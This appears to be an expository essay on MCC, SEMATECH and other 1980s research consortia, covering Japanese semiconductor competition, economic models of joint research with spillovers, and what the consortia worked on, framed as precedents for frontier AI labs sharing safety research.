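# SEMATECH, MCC and other industry research consortia as precedents for AI labs

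## Why rival computer and chip makers formed research consortia

A research consortium is a body that several firms, often competitors, jointly fund and direct to do research for all of them. It is one kind of research joint venture, the term economists and lawyers use for any arrangement in which separate firms do research together. The usual examples are two American consortia of the 1980s, both set up in Austin, Texas, in response to Japanese competition. A group of computer and chip makers formed the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC) in 1982 to work on the computers of the following decade. SEMATECH, short for Semiconductor Manufacturing Technology, followed in 1987 and worked on how to make chips. Both are now precedents for proposals that competing AI companies pool part of their research.

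Members of a consortium still compete with one another, so they have to find research whose results they are willing to share, usually called precompetitive research. They can share these results because each will still compete on the products built with them. SEMATECH's members, for example, shared work on the machines and processes of chip production but kept their chip designs to themselves. Mayer (1989) wrote in *SEMATECH Progress and Prospects*, the first report of the federal council that Congress set up to review the consortium, that such research must be far enough from the finished product for members to cooperate, but near enough to be of practical use while it still matters commercially.

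### Japan's advance in memory chips

The alarm began with dynamic random access memory (DRAM), the chip that holds a computer's working data. American firms had almost the whole market in the mid-1970s, but Japanese firms got an opening late in that decade, when demand exceeded what American factories could supply. Clifford's *Dreaming Up the Future Computer*, a magazine account of MCC's first months, traced the shortage to the recession of 1974–75, when American companies slowed their investment and Japanese companies did not. Fifteen American manufacturers had made the memory chip that stored about 16,000 bits. Only Motorola, Intel and Mostek made its successor, the 64K chip, in any volume, and together they lost $46.5 million on it in 1982. Mayer counted two American "merchant" firms still making DRAMs by 1986.

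Merchant firms make chips mainly to sell, while captive producers, such as IBM at the time, make them for their own machines. The size of the American decline depends on whether captive producers are counted. The table compares figures from the Defense Science Board (1987), a panel that advises the Pentagon, with those from *The Benefits and Risks of Federal Funding for Sematech* (Webre 1987), a study for the Congressional Budget Office.

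| Share of world market | US, mid-1970s | US, mid-1980s | Japan, mid-1970s | Japan, mid-1980s | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips from merchant firms | nearly 60% | below 45% | 20% | just over 45% | Defense Science Board |
| Chips from merchant and captive firms | 67% | 50% | 25% | 39% | Defense Science Board |
| Chips from merchant and captive firms | about 75% | 55% | 15% | 40% | Webre |
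| DRAMs on the open market | near 100% | under 5% | – | – | Defense Science Board |
| DRAMs on the open market | over 75% | under 25% | – | – | Webre |

The two DRAM figures differ widely, probably in part because in one passage the Board ties its 5 percent to the most advanced generation of the chip. By either figure, American merchant firms had lost most of the memory market in about ten years. In 1986 Japan also passed the United States in merchant sales of all chips.

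American makers of chip-making equipment also lost market share, falling from 70 percent of the world market in 1982 to 59 percent in 1987, according to Mayer. Mayer's example is the stepper, the machine that projects circuit patterns onto silicon. In 1981 the American firm GCA sold 175 of the 240 steppers sold worldwide, and Nikon sold 15. In 1985 Nikon sold 145 and GCA sold 115.

Memory chips mattered beyond their sales because manufacturers used them to learn how to improve their production processes. A DRAM chip is one simple cell repeated many thousands of times, so faults in the process show up clearly, and a factory makes enough of the chips to correct its mistakes. American executives feared that whoever led in memory would come to lead in every other kind of chip.

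Webre offered a calmer reading, pointing out that world chip production fell by 13.2 percent between 1984 and 1985 while American production fell by 19.4 percent. American output would have dropped by 13.2 percent even if every country had kept its share, so roughly two-thirds of the fall came from a worldwide slump and only a third from foreign gains. American firms also kept a strong lead in microprocessors, the chips that run programs, because so much existing software worked only on their designs. But they could no longer make standard chips as cheaply and reliably as their rivals, and SEMATECH's founders focused on that problem.

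### The two Japanese programmes

Americans who wanted a consortium had a Japanese model in mind. In 1976 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) brought five competing chip firms into a joint research association on very large scale integration (VLSI), the technology for packing very many transistors onto one chip. The government provided seed money, and the project had produced more than 1,000 patents by the time it ended in 1980. Webre described SEMATECH as patterned on this association. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *SEMATECH semiconductor manufacturing equipment development* says that American legislators also had the association's success in mind when they eased the antitrust rules for joint research in 1984.

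The Japanese approach was attractive because firms shared the development of basic technology, which saved them from each paying for the same work, and then competed on products. Yoshi Tsurumi, a professor of international business, told Clifford that Japanese companies pool their resources for basic research and then "compete like hell" once it produces results.

It is harder to say how much the joint research contributed. The Defense Science Board thought it was a major reason for Japan's success, but gave more weight to differences in industrial structure and practice. Every year from 1970 to 1985, Japanese chip makers put a larger share of their sales into plant and equipment than American merchant firms did, about 35 percent compared with 20 percent. They belonged to large, diversified electronics companies that could support a chip division through a bad year, and for part of the 1980s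 they borrowed more cheaply. A shared laboratory could copy the joint research but not these other advantages. The Board also mentioned allegations of trade barriers and sales below cost, but did not think that ending these practices would solve the American industry's problems.

The other programme, MITI's Fifth Generation project, looked further ahead. Launched in 1982, it aimed to develop a new kind of computer. Clifford described eight computer manufacturers working with the national telephone company, put the project's cost at $450 million, and expected the participating companies to pay most of it. The goals included machines that could understand human speech, and supercomputers, which only two American firms, Control Data and Cray Research, had built until then. The project threatened American makers of large computers, as VLSI had threatened American chip makers, and the chairman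 of one of the computer companies organized the first response.

### Norris, Inman and the founding of MCC

William Norris was chairman of Control Data, a Minneapolis maker of large computers. He had campaigned for some time against what he considered Japan's unfair practice of picking industries for rapid growth, though his proposal to ban Japanese graduate students from American universities failed. He argued for joint research partly on financial grounds, telling a gathering of executives that American computer and chip firms faced scarce and expensive capital just when new technology demanded much more of it. Several companies together might match a national programme that none could match alone.

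The companies chose Bobby Inman to run MCC. He was a retired admiral who had directed the National Security Agency and then served as deputy director of the CIA until June 1982. He became MCC's first president and chief executive on January 21, 1983, according to Texas State University. He had worked for none of the firms he had to keep working together, and he knew Washington. Clifford thought Inman's knowledge of Washington might prove useful because the Pentagon's research agency, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), was starting its own supercomputer programme. Inman admitted that MCC and the DARPA programme might compete for the same people.

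Counts of the first members vary, probably because firms were still joining. Time's *A U.S. high-tech combine* reported ten companies when Inman was appointed, Bivens (1985), in the *Philadelphia Inquirer*, reported twelve charter members, and Clifford listed thirteen. Members included the computer makers Control Data, Digital Equipment, Honeywell, NCR and Sperry, and the chip makers Advanced Micro Devices, Mostek, Motorola and National Semiconductor. The other four were Allied, Harris, RCA and the defence contractor Martin Marietta.

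Intel and Texas Instruments stayed out of MCC, and so did the two largest companies in the field, IBM and AT&T. IBM reportedly feared another round of antitrust litigation. Clifford thought it more likely that IBM had more to lose in trade secrets than it stood to gain by joining. He also suspected that the members had joined forces to compete with IBM and AT&T as much as with Japan. IBM's revenue from electronics alone, nearly $29 billion, almost equalled the $32 billion of all thirteen members combined. If he was right, MCC was from the start an alliance of mid-ranking companies against stronger rivals both at home and in Japan.

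The members also faced antitrust risk. The Justice Department gave MCC an informal go-ahead in December 1982, but MCC's backers thought this offered too little protection and pressed for the law that Congress passed in 1984.

Austin won the competition to host MCC against a field of 57 cities, according to IC2 Institute, a research institute at the University of Texas at Austin. Inman was a Texan and a graduate of the university, but in *R&D Collaboration on Trial*, IC2 Institute's book on MCC, David Gibson and Everett Rogers emphasize alliances between public bodies and private interests in the city and the state. Austin PBS's *Austin Revealed* names Pike Powers, an attorney and chief of staff to Governor Mark White, as one of the people who brought the consortium to Austin. Texas had reason to try hard because it was coming to see that oil would not keep it prosperous forever, and high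 technology looked like a substitute, as Texas Monthly's *The Chips Are Down* recalled.

### From the Defense Science Board to SEMATECH

Chip makers had already designed a joint effort of their own in 1981 and 1982, called Operation Leapfrog, with some of the aims that SEMATECH later took up. It collapsed when chip sales boomed in 1983 and 1984, and Webre asked whether a new consortium would survive a strong market any better. The Semiconductor Research Corporation, a more modest body founded in 1982, did last. It funds university research on behalf of its member firms.

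The slump of 1985–86, in which American merchant chipmakers lost an estimated $2 billion, revived the larger idea, and this time the argument came from the Pentagon. The Defense Science Board asked a task force led by Norman Augustine, the president of the defence contractor Martin Marietta, to find out how far American weapons had come to depend on foreign chips. The task force heard some 50 expert witnesses over about ten months and reported in February 1987.

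It argued that American forces relied on better technology to offset larger enemy numbers, and that this technology depended on electronics, which in turn depended on semiconductors. A country could lead in semiconductors only if its firms made them competitively in high volume, and only the commercial market was large enough to support that volume. American firms were losing that market, so American weapons would soon depend on foreign suppliers for their best parts. The Pentagon accounted for less than 10 percent of world chip sales, so it could not solve the problem by buying more chips itself and had to help the commercial industry.

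The argument is perhaps weak in linking memory chips to everything else, since American firms still led in microprocessors without leading in DRAMs. The Board answered that design and specialty firms would eventually have to buy their equipment and materials from foreign competitors, and would then be at those competitors' mercy.

Its main recommendation was a manufacturing institute organized as a consortium. Member firms would put up about $250 million to start it, and the Defense Department would add about $200 million a year for five years. The institute would develop production methods for very advanced memory chips, borrow staff from its members, and sell some chips on the open market to show that its methods worked at low cost.

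The Semiconductor Industry Association, the chip makers' trade body, had a task force working towards the same goal. The U.S. Senate's *Issues Confronting the Semiconductor Industry* (1987) records that Augustine testified to the Senate on March 3, 1987. Robert Noyce of Intel testified for the association the same day. IBM had stayed out of MCC and had seemed to have the most to lose by sharing, but by then it was leading the drive for a chip cooperative, according to Tech Monitor. Sanford Kane, an IBM vice president, later explained that the company preferred to buy close to home and did not want to depend on Japanese competitors for chips or for the machines that make them.

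Not everyone wanted the government involved. *Implementing the CHIPS Act*, a look back at SEMATECH by the think tank CSIS, describes how the proposal became a test case in the debate over whether Washington should have an industrial policy at all. Others agreed there was a problem but objected to Defense Department funding. McCarten, in *Breaking the Grip of High-Tech Imports*, objected to putting the military in charge. Webre, who made no recommendation, observed that the Defense Department was used to improving chip performance with cost as a secondary concern, and had little experience with technology that had to sell commercially.

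Congress sided with the supporters, but its defence authorization law for 1988 and 1989 provided about $100 million a year, half of what the Board had requested. The plan to sell chips was dropped, and SEMATECH's charter barred it from selling them.

Fourteen firms founded the consortium. Six of them were on Clifford's list of MCC members: Motorola, National Semiconductor, Advanced Micro Devices, Harris, NCR and Digital Equipment. The founders also included all four large companies that had stayed out of MCC (IBM, AT&T, Intel and Texas Instruments). Hewlett-Packard, Micron Technology, LSI Logic and Rockwell International made up the rest.

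Cities competed for SEMATECH as they had for MCC, and Austin won again. The University of Texas, the state and the city offered money and benefits that Mayer valued at $68 million, including $38 million from the university towards construction.

After a long search for a leader, Noyce himself became SEMATECH's first long-term chief executive in 1988. He had co-founded Intel and was one of the inventors of the integrated circuit, so few people in the industry could easily refuse him. CSIS credits him and his successor, William Spencer, with cajoling member companies into lending the consortium some of their best engineers.

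### How the two differed at the start

MCC and SEMATECH differed most plainly in their funding. MCC was a for-profit corporation funded by its member companies, with a projected budget of $50 million to $100 million a year. SEMATECH was a non-profit with a planned budget of about $200 million a year. Its members were to pay half, the Defense Department paid most of the rest, and state and local government supplied the remainder, largely in tax relief and cheap leases. Noyce told Mayer that the federal decision to take part had done much to convince the companies that SEMATECH would last. By his account, public money helped secure the companies' commitment as well as pay for equipment. But he was not a neutral witness, because the consortium's funding was up for renewal every year.

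The two consortia also did different kinds of research. MCC planned programmes of six to ten years on long-range questions in computing, including artificial intelligence, software tools, computer-aided chip design and chip packaging. According to *Cooperation is key*, an interview with Inman, its members invested in return for a three-year lead in using the results. SEMATECH worked on a problem its members already had in their factories. By 1993 it was to run a production line that made finer circuits than any then in mass production, six to twelve months ahead of the leading foreign firms.

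MCC's members also had less in common than SEMATECH's. They included computer makers, chip makers and a defence contractor, which would use any new kind of computer in quite different ways. SEMATECH's fourteen members all made semiconductors on much the same equipment and had lost ground to the same competitors.

### Chronology

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1976–1980 | Five Japanese chip firms carry out the VLSI project under MITI |
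| 1981–1982 | American chip makers plan Operation Leapfrog, which later founders |
| 1982 | Japan starts the Fifth Generation project; American firms form MCC and the Semiconductor Research Corporation |
| 1983 | Inman takes charge of MCC; Austin wins the competition to house it |
| 1984 | Congress passes the National Cooperative Research Act |
| 1986 | Japan passes the United States in merchant chip sales; the two governments sign a semiconductor trade accord |
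| 1987 | The Defense Science Board reports in February; fourteen firms found SEMATECH |
| 1988 | SEMATECH begins work in Austin; Noyce becomes chief executive |
| 1989 | SEMATECH turns its main effort to manufacturing equipment |
| 1990 | Spencer succeeds Noyce at SEMATECH; Craig Fields, formerly of DARPA, takes over MCC |
| 1992 | The Semiconductor Industry Association starts a national technology roadmap, with SEMATECH in a central role |
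| 1996 | SEMATECH receives its last federal matching funds |
| 1998 | SEMATECH admits foreign companies as International SEMATECH |
| 2000 | MCC's board votes to dissolve the consortium |
| 2007 | SEMATECH moves its headquarters to Albany, New York |
| 2015 | SUNY Polytechnic, a state institution in Albany, absorbs SEMATECH |

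## When rivals gain from doing research together

A research result costs the same to produce whether one firm uses it or ten. If each of SEMATECH's fourteen members would otherwise have spent a dollar on the same project, a joint laboratory could do the work for one dollar and save thirteen. But working separately, the firms might have tried different approaches, and one might have worked where the others failed. And a firm that wanted the result to get ahead of the other thirteen loses that advantage by sharing it. Since the 1980s, economists have tried to work out when the savings outweigh these losses, both for the firms and for their customers.

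### What firms gain and lose by pooling

Splitting the cost can make research worthwhile when no firm would pay for it alone. Flamm and Wang's *SEMATECH Revisited* describes two firms that each need the same groundwork before developing their own products. Suppose the groundwork costs 60, each product costs another 30 to develop, and each will bring in 80. A firm working alone would spend 90 to earn 80, so neither starts. If they split the cost of the groundwork, each spends 60 in total and both products go ahead.

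Pooling also helps when research has spillovers, meaning benefits that reach other firms without payment. A firm has less reason to pay for research if its rivals will learn from it for nothing. Spillovers can be large. *R&D Cooperation and Competition* (Katz and Ordover, 1990) cites estimates that in 1981 research in the chemical and machinery industries returned about twice as much to society as to the firms that paid for it, and research in scientific instruments about ten times as much. If the firms agree in advance to share the cost, each helps pay for results it would otherwise have received for free.

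A firm could instead do the research alone and license the result. But a buyer will want to see an unpatented result before paying for it, and may then use it without paying. Even when a result is protected, the threat of a high licence fee can lead firms to duplicate research. Katz and Ordover imagine two firms in separate markets that would both profit from the same innovation. It would be cheapest for one to develop it and license it to the other, but the firm that waited might have to pay its whole gain as a fee. So both firms do the research, unless they agree on terms beforehand.

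The same spillovers give firms a reason to free ride. A firm that expects to pick up the results anyway can stay out of the venture, or join and contribute as little as possible. Katz and Ordover therefore doubted the popular belief that American firms would cooperate widely if antitrust law let them. Their example was U.S. Memories, a proposed joint producer of memory chips, which failed because many leading computer companies preferred to keep buying from their existing suppliers.

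Whether members gain from joint research also depends heavily on how closely they compete. If they sell identical goods and compete on price, they soon have to cut prices by the amount of any cost saving they share. Customers then get the whole benefit, so the firms have no reason to pay for the research. Firms that sell in unrelated markets do not have this problem.

### A model of two competing firms

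The standard model comes from d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, who mentioned MCC and Japan's VLSI project as examples of the cooperation they had in mind. Two firms sell the same product at a price P = a − bQ, where Q is their total output. Without research, each unit costs A to make. Firm i's research, x_i, lowers its own unit cost by x_i and its rival's by βx_i, so firm i's unit cost is

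A − x_i − βx_j

The spillover β ranges from 0, when a rival gains nothing from a firm's research, to 1, when the rival gains as much as the firm does. For a firm to cut its costs by x, it must spend γx²/2 on research, so each further cut is more expensive than the last.

The firms first choose how much research to do and then how much to produce. In the second step each chooses its output taking the other's as given, which leads to

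q_i = [(a − A) + (2 − β)x_i + (2β − 1)x_j] / 3b

If each firm chose its research to maximize its own profit, research per firm is

x = (a − A)(2 − β) / [4.5bγ − (2 − β)(1 + β)]

If the firms chose their research together to maximize their joint profit, but still compete on output, it is

x = (a − A)(1 + β) / [4.5bγ − (1 + β)²]

Coordination here means only that the firms agree on how much research to do. It doesn't change the rate at which results leak. The table gives the outcomes for a − A = 10, b = 1 and γ = 2. In its last two rows, β is 1, which means the firms share all their results.

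| Spillover β | How firms choose research | Research per firm | Fall in each firm's unit cost | Total output | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Separately | 2.63 | 3.16 | 8.77 | 12.3 |
| 0.2 | Together | 1.59 | 1.90 | 7.94 | 13.2 |
| 0.8 | Separately | 1.75 | 3.16 | 8.77 | 16.2 |
| 0.8 | Together | 3.13 | 5.63 | 10.42 | 17.4 |
| 1 | Separately | 1.43 | 2.86 | 8.57 | 16.3 |
| 1 | Together | 4.00 | 8.00 | 12.00 | 20.0 |

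Coordination raises research per firm from about 1.75 to 3.13 when spillovers are high (β = 0.8), but cuts it from about 2.63 to 1.59 when they are low (β = 0.2).

The switch comes at β = 0.5 because a rival's research affects a firm's own output through the term (2β − 1)x_j in the output equation. Each unit of the rival's research lowers the firm's own cost by β, which raises its output by 2β/(3b). It also lowers the rival's cost by 1, which lowers the firm's output by 1/(3b). The two effects cancel when β is 0.5, and both formulas then give research of 2.22. A firm acting alone ignores how its research affects its rival's profit. Firms maximizing their joint profit take that effect into account, so they do more research than separate firms if it helps the rival on balance, and less if it hurts. The exact threshold depends on the simple demand curve and on the assumption that firms compete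 by choosing quantities.

Coordination raises profits in both cases, since the firms could always have chosen the same research they would have done separately. Their customers gain only when spillovers are high. At β = 0.8 coordination raises output by about 19 percent, which lowers the price, but at β = 0.2 it cuts output by almost 10 percent. So rivals' interest in coordinating their research isn't evidence that anyone else will benefit.

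The model also gives a reason to keep firms competing in the product market. If the two firms coordinated output as well as research at β = 0.8, research would rise further, to 3.78 per firm, because they would keep more of the gain. But output would fall to 8.40, less than with no cooperation at all. The 1988 paper wrongly ranked full cooperation as coming closest to the socially best amount of research when spillovers are low. In an erratum with the same title, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) corrected this to no cooperation.

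### Sharing results as well as budgets

A real consortium usually passes results to its members, which changes the spillover. In *An Analysis of Cooperative Research and Development*, Katz (1986) let firms decide whether to join, and then how to share costs and results. Firms that share only costs do more research, because each pays only part of the cost of its extra work, but firms that share only results do less, because each dollar they spend helps their rivals more than before. Katz showed that royalty-free cross-licensing of patents lowers innovation for this second reason, even though it makes research more efficient.

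He found that industry-wide agreements tend to benefit society when members compete weakly, when results would leak anyway, when extensive sharing is technically possible, and when the research is basic.

*Research Joint Ventures and R&D Cartels* (Kamien, Muller and Zang, 1992) compares rivals that share research results, coordinate research budgets, do both or do neither. Flamm and Wang summarize this line of work in terms of a firm's "effective" research, meaning its own research plus whatever reaches it from other firms. In their summary, the amount of effective research is lowest when firms share all their results but each decides what to contribute, and highest when they share everything and commit to joint budgets. According to *Competing Research Joint Ventures* (Kamien and Zang, 1993), sharing everything under joint budgets also brings lower prices and higher profits than the other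 three arrangements.

The last rows of the table show the effect of commitment when firms share all their results. With commitment, each firm's unit cost falls by 8. Without it, the cost falls by only 2.86, less than if the firms had never cooperated, because a member that will receive every result regardless has good reason to free-ride and let the others pay for the research. The ranking differs slightly in d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's version, where coordinating budgets at low spillovers does even worse.

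SEMATECH fits none of these cases exactly. Its members committed money to common projects but kept competing through their own research, and the government paid part of the cost. Flamm and Wang point out that the models leave out subsidies and mostly leave out ventures that only some of an industry's firms join.

### How many approaches to try

These models assume that research reliably lowers costs if a firm spends enough, but firms often do not know which approach will work. *Research Joint Ventures* (Brunner, Letina and Schmutzler, 2022) models two firms choosing among many approaches, only one of which succeeds. Each firm has a limited budget and pays interest on anything it borrows.

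If the firms compete closely and can borrow cheaply, a joint venture tries fewer approaches than the two firms would have tried separately, because neither can win a lead over the other. If borrowing is expensive enough, the venture tries more approaches, because it stops paying twice for the same one and spends the savings on others. It can be more likely to succeed while spending less, so a fall in research spending does not by itself show that a venture has harmed innovation. When competition is weak, a venture improves the chance of success even without spillovers or financing problems. But Brunner and colleagues also found cases where firms profit from a venture that makes success less likely, because the venture saves them money.

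Having more than one consortium can preserve some rivalry. Kamien and Zang found that splitting an industry-wide venture lowers product prices in some circumstances, and that exactly two competing ventures then work best. Another way is to let members keep their own research programmes. If a consortium deliberately slows research, a member may then find it profitable to go ahead alone, although Katz and Ordover warn that the cost of setting up a second laboratory may deter it. Joint and separate research can also complement each other. In the two-firm model of *The Allocation of Resources to Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D*, firms do both at once, and joint research makes up 20 to 80 percent of the total, with a larger share when spillovers are higher.

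### Secrecy, unequal members and outsiders

The basic model treats the spillover as a fixed number, but firms can lower it by keeping secrets. Secrecy makes licensing difficult, so an agreement made in advance may be the only way to share results. Secrecy also makes firms afraid to join. The companies in Japan's VLSI project worried about giving away what they already knew, and used the new cooperative laboratories only for the research furthest from finished products. One company led each laboratory and supplied most of its staff. According to Katz and Ordover, only 16 percent of the project's patents came from researchers at different companies working together or from MITI.

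Firms also differ in what they bring to joint research. Atallah (2005), in *Research Joint Ventures Cartelization with Asymmetric R&D Spillovers*, found that a firm prefers to stay separate when little of its own research leaks out and much of its rival's does. The economist Franklin Fisher gave an example in a comment published with Katz and Ordover's paper. In 1976, the airlines obtained an antitrust exemption to develop a joint reservation system for travel agents, but United and American, which already had good systems, refused to join. They did not want to give their advantage to competitors, and they could list their own flights first on their own systems.

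A venture that maximizes its members' profits ignores its effects on everyone else. Outsiders can gain if results leak to them or if suppliers sell them improved machines, but members have reasons to prevent this. SEMATECH tried to restrict what equipment makers passed on to customers outside the consortium. Katz and Ordover also report a result by Katz and Carl Shapiro that a larger venture may license its results to fewer firms than a smaller one, because a new licensee would hurt the sales of more members. The simple models also assume that members compete as hard on products as before, though there is some evidence of collusion.

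### When safety research has high spillovers

Safety research can fall on either side of the line. In their erratum, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin list three things that affect β. General research leaks more than work on a particular product, results are easier to reuse when products are standardized, and members can raise β by contract, up to 1 if they run an integrated laboratory.

This suggests that spillovers between frontier AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models, are high when other labs can read about a general method and apply it to their own models, such as a published test for dangerous behaviour. Spillovers are low when a result depends on the details of one company's model or training data, or when the company keeps it secret.

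Rivals also lose little by sharing research that does not win customers. Many of the ventures that had registered under the National Cooperative Research Act by 1989 were doing environmental or safety research, or responding to government directives. Katz and Ordover thought that the results of such work might leak more than average, and that much of it would not affect competition because customers do not notice the benefit. AI labs would lose more by sharing such work if it also made their models more reliable for paying users, because they would give up a selling point.

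If safety results already leak, labs working separately will tend to spend too little on them, and an agreement on budgets alone could raise the total. If results do not leak, the same agreement could reduce research, as it does at β = 0.2 in the table. The labs would then need to share results and commit money at the same time. In both cases they would count only the harm they have to pay for, so even a venture that works well for its members may do less safety research than the public would want.

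## What MCC and SEMATECH worked on together and what they left out

MCC and SEMATECH both changed their research plans within a few years of opening. MCC began with long-range questions about computing and moved towards smaller projects that its members could use soon. SEMATECH first tried to develop complete methods of making chips, then turned to improving the machines that American suppliers sold to chip makers. Much of the pressure to change came from the members, as MCC's members made little use of its research and SEMATECH's members would not share the production methods they competed on.

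### MCC's four programmes

MCC started with four programmes: chip packaging, software tools, computer-aided chip design and advanced computer architecture, which included the work on artificial intelligence. Packaging is the casing that protects a chip and the connections that carry electricity in and out of it.

According to Texas Monthly, each founding company paid a single fee of $500,000 for its shares and then paid extra for whichever of the four projects it wanted. A chip maker could support packaging and leave software to the computer makers. This suited companies with so little in common, but it made every project depend on a few subscribers, any of which might lose interest.

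Packaging was the most productive programme. The group improved modules that hold several chips in one package and designed a more compact wiring board to mount them on. It also helped develop tape-automated bonding, a way of attaching chips to flexible plastic tape that comes on reels. A company could use these methods with whatever chips it made, so joint work on them probably revealed little about its products.

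MCC's chip-design programme did badly. Its spokesman, Bill Stotesbery, called computer-aided design "the closest thing we had to a failure". From 1985 to 1988 MCC's researchers wrote 70 percent of their design software in LISP, a programming language that many people then expected to become dominant, but none of the member companies adopted the language. Meanwhile a new industry began to sell design software, so MCC's version was no longer needed.

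The riskiest project was Cyc, which Doug Lenat came from Stanford University to direct in 1984. Lenat thought that a computer would need common sense to understand ordinary language, and that people could supply it by writing down enough of what they take for granted. His team kept diaries of daily life, visited shops, read through the Yellow Pages and interviewed small children, but in the end relied mostly on introspection. MCC funded the work for ten years, and even then nobody could tell whether it would prove important or useless. Commercial companies almost never support research of this kind, so Cyc is a good example of what a consortium can add, but it also shows that members may wait more than a decade to learn whether the research is useful.

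### Why MCC's projects became shorter

Many members were unwilling to wait. Leonard Weisberg, a Honeywell vice president, said his company had spent more than $16 million in the early years and gotten nothing for it. When he asked at meetings what the researchers expected to accomplish, nobody could tell him.

Jerry Werner, a former MCC researcher, recalled that member companies hesitated to describe their problems in detail because competitors might hear of them. So the researchers often had to choose problems without knowing which ones the members most needed to solve. Even when a project succeeded, members might leave the report unread.

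Grant Dove, who succeeded Inman, shortened the timetable of many projects. Dove said that chief executives willing to invest for the long term ("kings") conceive large projects, but vice presidents with nearer profit targets ("dukes and barons") end up capturing them (Mayer 1990, in *SEMATECH 1990*, the federal advisory council's second report). MCC depended almost entirely on subscriptions for its budget of $65 million a year, so it had to satisfy the vice presidents.

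Events outside MCC had the same effect. The market for large computers was collapsing, and members under pressure to save money found it easier to cut a consortium in Texas than their own staff. Japan's Fifth Generation project also proved much less threatening than members had feared. By the early 1990s, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *The Government Role in Civilian Technology* (1992), MCC was focusing more on small improvements and had expanded into areas such as quality assurance and marketing.

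Shorter projects had the advantage that somebody at a member company might be ready to use the result. But members can often do short projects themselves, which weakens the case for a consortium. Mayer also saw projects get shorter at SEMATECH, and thought this tended to happen wherever consortia were exposed to the market.

### SEMATECH's shared production line

SEMATECH's founders planned to develop whole manufacturing processes at a shared plant in Austin and then pass them to the members. They meant to spend more than 80 percent of the budget in-house, according to *Federal Research: Lessons Learned From SEMATECH* (1992) by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress and reviewed the consortium every year.

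Making a chip takes more than a hundred steps. Machines project a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer, etch the pattern into the surface and implant atoms that change how the silicon conducts. They repeat this for 8 to 20 layers, with metal wiring on top. Engineers can't tell which chips work until late in the process, after they have paid for most of the steps. The share of good chips, known as the yield, can be as low as 10 or 15 percent when a factory starts making a complex chip, and can reach 80 percent or more as its engineers gain experience.

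Much of a chip maker's advantage lies in that experience. If two firms spend the same amount on each wafer, a firm with an 80 percent yield gets a third more good chips than one with a 60 percent yield. The firm with the higher yield would lose this cost advantage if it taught the other its methods.

SEMATECH planned to make circuits with finer lines in each of three phases: 0.8 microns wide in 1989, 0.5 microns in 1991 and 0.35 microns in 1993. (A micron is a millionth of a metre.) It needed real chips to practise on, and two members supplied them. IBM provided a DRAM that held about four million bits, and AT&T provided a static memory chip, or SRAM, that held about 64,000. Both companies also sent staff from their factories to help transfer the technology. SEMATECH finished the first SRAMs made entirely in Austin on March 27, 1989, three days ahead of schedule.

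What the other members could learn from this success was limited because AT&T considered its SRAM technology proprietary. SEMATECH could not give them the process flow data, the detailed record of how to make the chip. SEMATECH's chief operating officer concluded that raising the SRAM's yield further would not benefit the other members, according to GAO's *Federal Research: The SEMATECH Consortium's Start-up Activities* (1989).

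The members also wanted different things. Mayer found that the largest already had advanced processes and saw SEMATECH mainly as a way to keep good American equipment suppliers in business, while smaller members hoped SEMATECH would give them such processes. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, described the same confusion in the National Research Council's *Securing the Future* (2003). He recalled that SEMATECH spent heavily on production lines at first and made little progress, partly because nobody could improve manufacturing much without running a factory at full volume.

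Running at full volume would have cost more than SEMATECH could afford. Noyce believed the consortium could pay for a complete production line only by selling chips, which its charter did not allow. A complete line would also have needed a saleable chip and the best process for making it, and it was doubtful whether any member would supply them.

In early 1989 SEMATECH cut back the first phase. It stopped making the IBM chip's transistors and kept only the later steps, which add the wiring between them. For the second phase it hired Hewlett-Packard to design test chips, and planned to give every member the full process data for those chips. This avoided the problem with AT&T's chip, though a process designed for demonstrations might leave out steps that a member needed for its own products.

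### The turn to equipment suppliers

SEMATECH reorganized in mid-1989 and made improving American equipment its main concern. Economists would call this a change from horizontal cooperation, between direct competitors, to vertical cooperation, between firms and their suppliers.

American suppliers' share of world sales of lithography equipment, the machines that print circuit patterns, fell from 71 percent in 1983 to 29 percent in 1988, according to GAO's *Federal Research: SEMATECH's Efforts to Strengthen the U.S. Semiconductor Industry* (1990). In early 1989 an internal SEMATECH study found that members expected to buy less than 40 percent of the equipment for their most advanced factories from American suppliers.

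Members worried about depending on Japanese suppliers for the rest. They told Mayer that several of these firms had delivered advanced machines to American customers at least two years late. When someone at an industry conference asked Nikon's chairman whether overseas chip makers would get its best lithography machines promptly, he reportedly answered, "We will provide it, when appropriate." A chip maker also has to share its designs and plans with its supplier to get the most out of a machine, and some Japanese suppliers had ties to rival chip makers.

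*The Evolving Role of Semiconductor Consortia in the United States and Japan* (Ham, Linden and Appleyard, 1998) gives members' reluctance to share process technology as the main reason for the change. GAO attributed it to the study of members' purchasing plans. But Noyce told Mayer that SEMATECH had decided by December 1988 to put more money into equipment, so the study probably reinforced an earlier decision. The two explanations are compatible, because the first plan required members to share the technology they most wanted to keep to themselves, while the suppliers' decline was a problem they all wanted solved.

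Equipment was much easier to agree on. Two chip makers that would never exchange process data could both complain that an etching machine broke down too often. The supplier would then sell the improved machine to both, and they would still compete on what they made with it.

SEMATECH's budget followed the new priorities. It planned to spend 20 percent of its budget on outside research in 1988, 30 percent in 1989, and 53 percent in 1990 ($137 million of $260 million). Its highest priority was what it called "show stoppers", tools that members could not do without and would otherwise have to buy abroad. Its second was "key enablers", which would give members an advantage if they arrived early, and its third was risky projects that no firm would try alone.

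SEMATECH could not afford to rescue every supplier. By one estimate, developing the next generation of chip-making tools would cost $2.5 billion. SEMATECH aimed to have one world-class American producer in each major category of equipment, and to support a second only in special cases, such as a firm with an entirely different design. This made the goal affordable but left a category dependent on one company's success.

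The change hurt some members. Harris and LSI Logic told GAO in 1992 that they had not received the returns they expected when they joined. Both had been more interested in improving manufacturing methods than in helping suppliers develop new machines.

Suppliers feared that their own secrets would leak to competing suppliers if they all worked in Austin, so SEMATECH moved most equipment projects to the suppliers' sites and generally let them keep the intellectual property.

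### How SEMATECH tested equipment

SEMATECH ran joint development projects to create new machines and a smaller programme to improve machines already on sale. The Austin plant became mainly a place to test both kinds of machine. Most American suppliers were small firms that could not afford a clean room, the nearly dust-free space that chip making requires, so they had few ways to see how their machines would perform in a factory.

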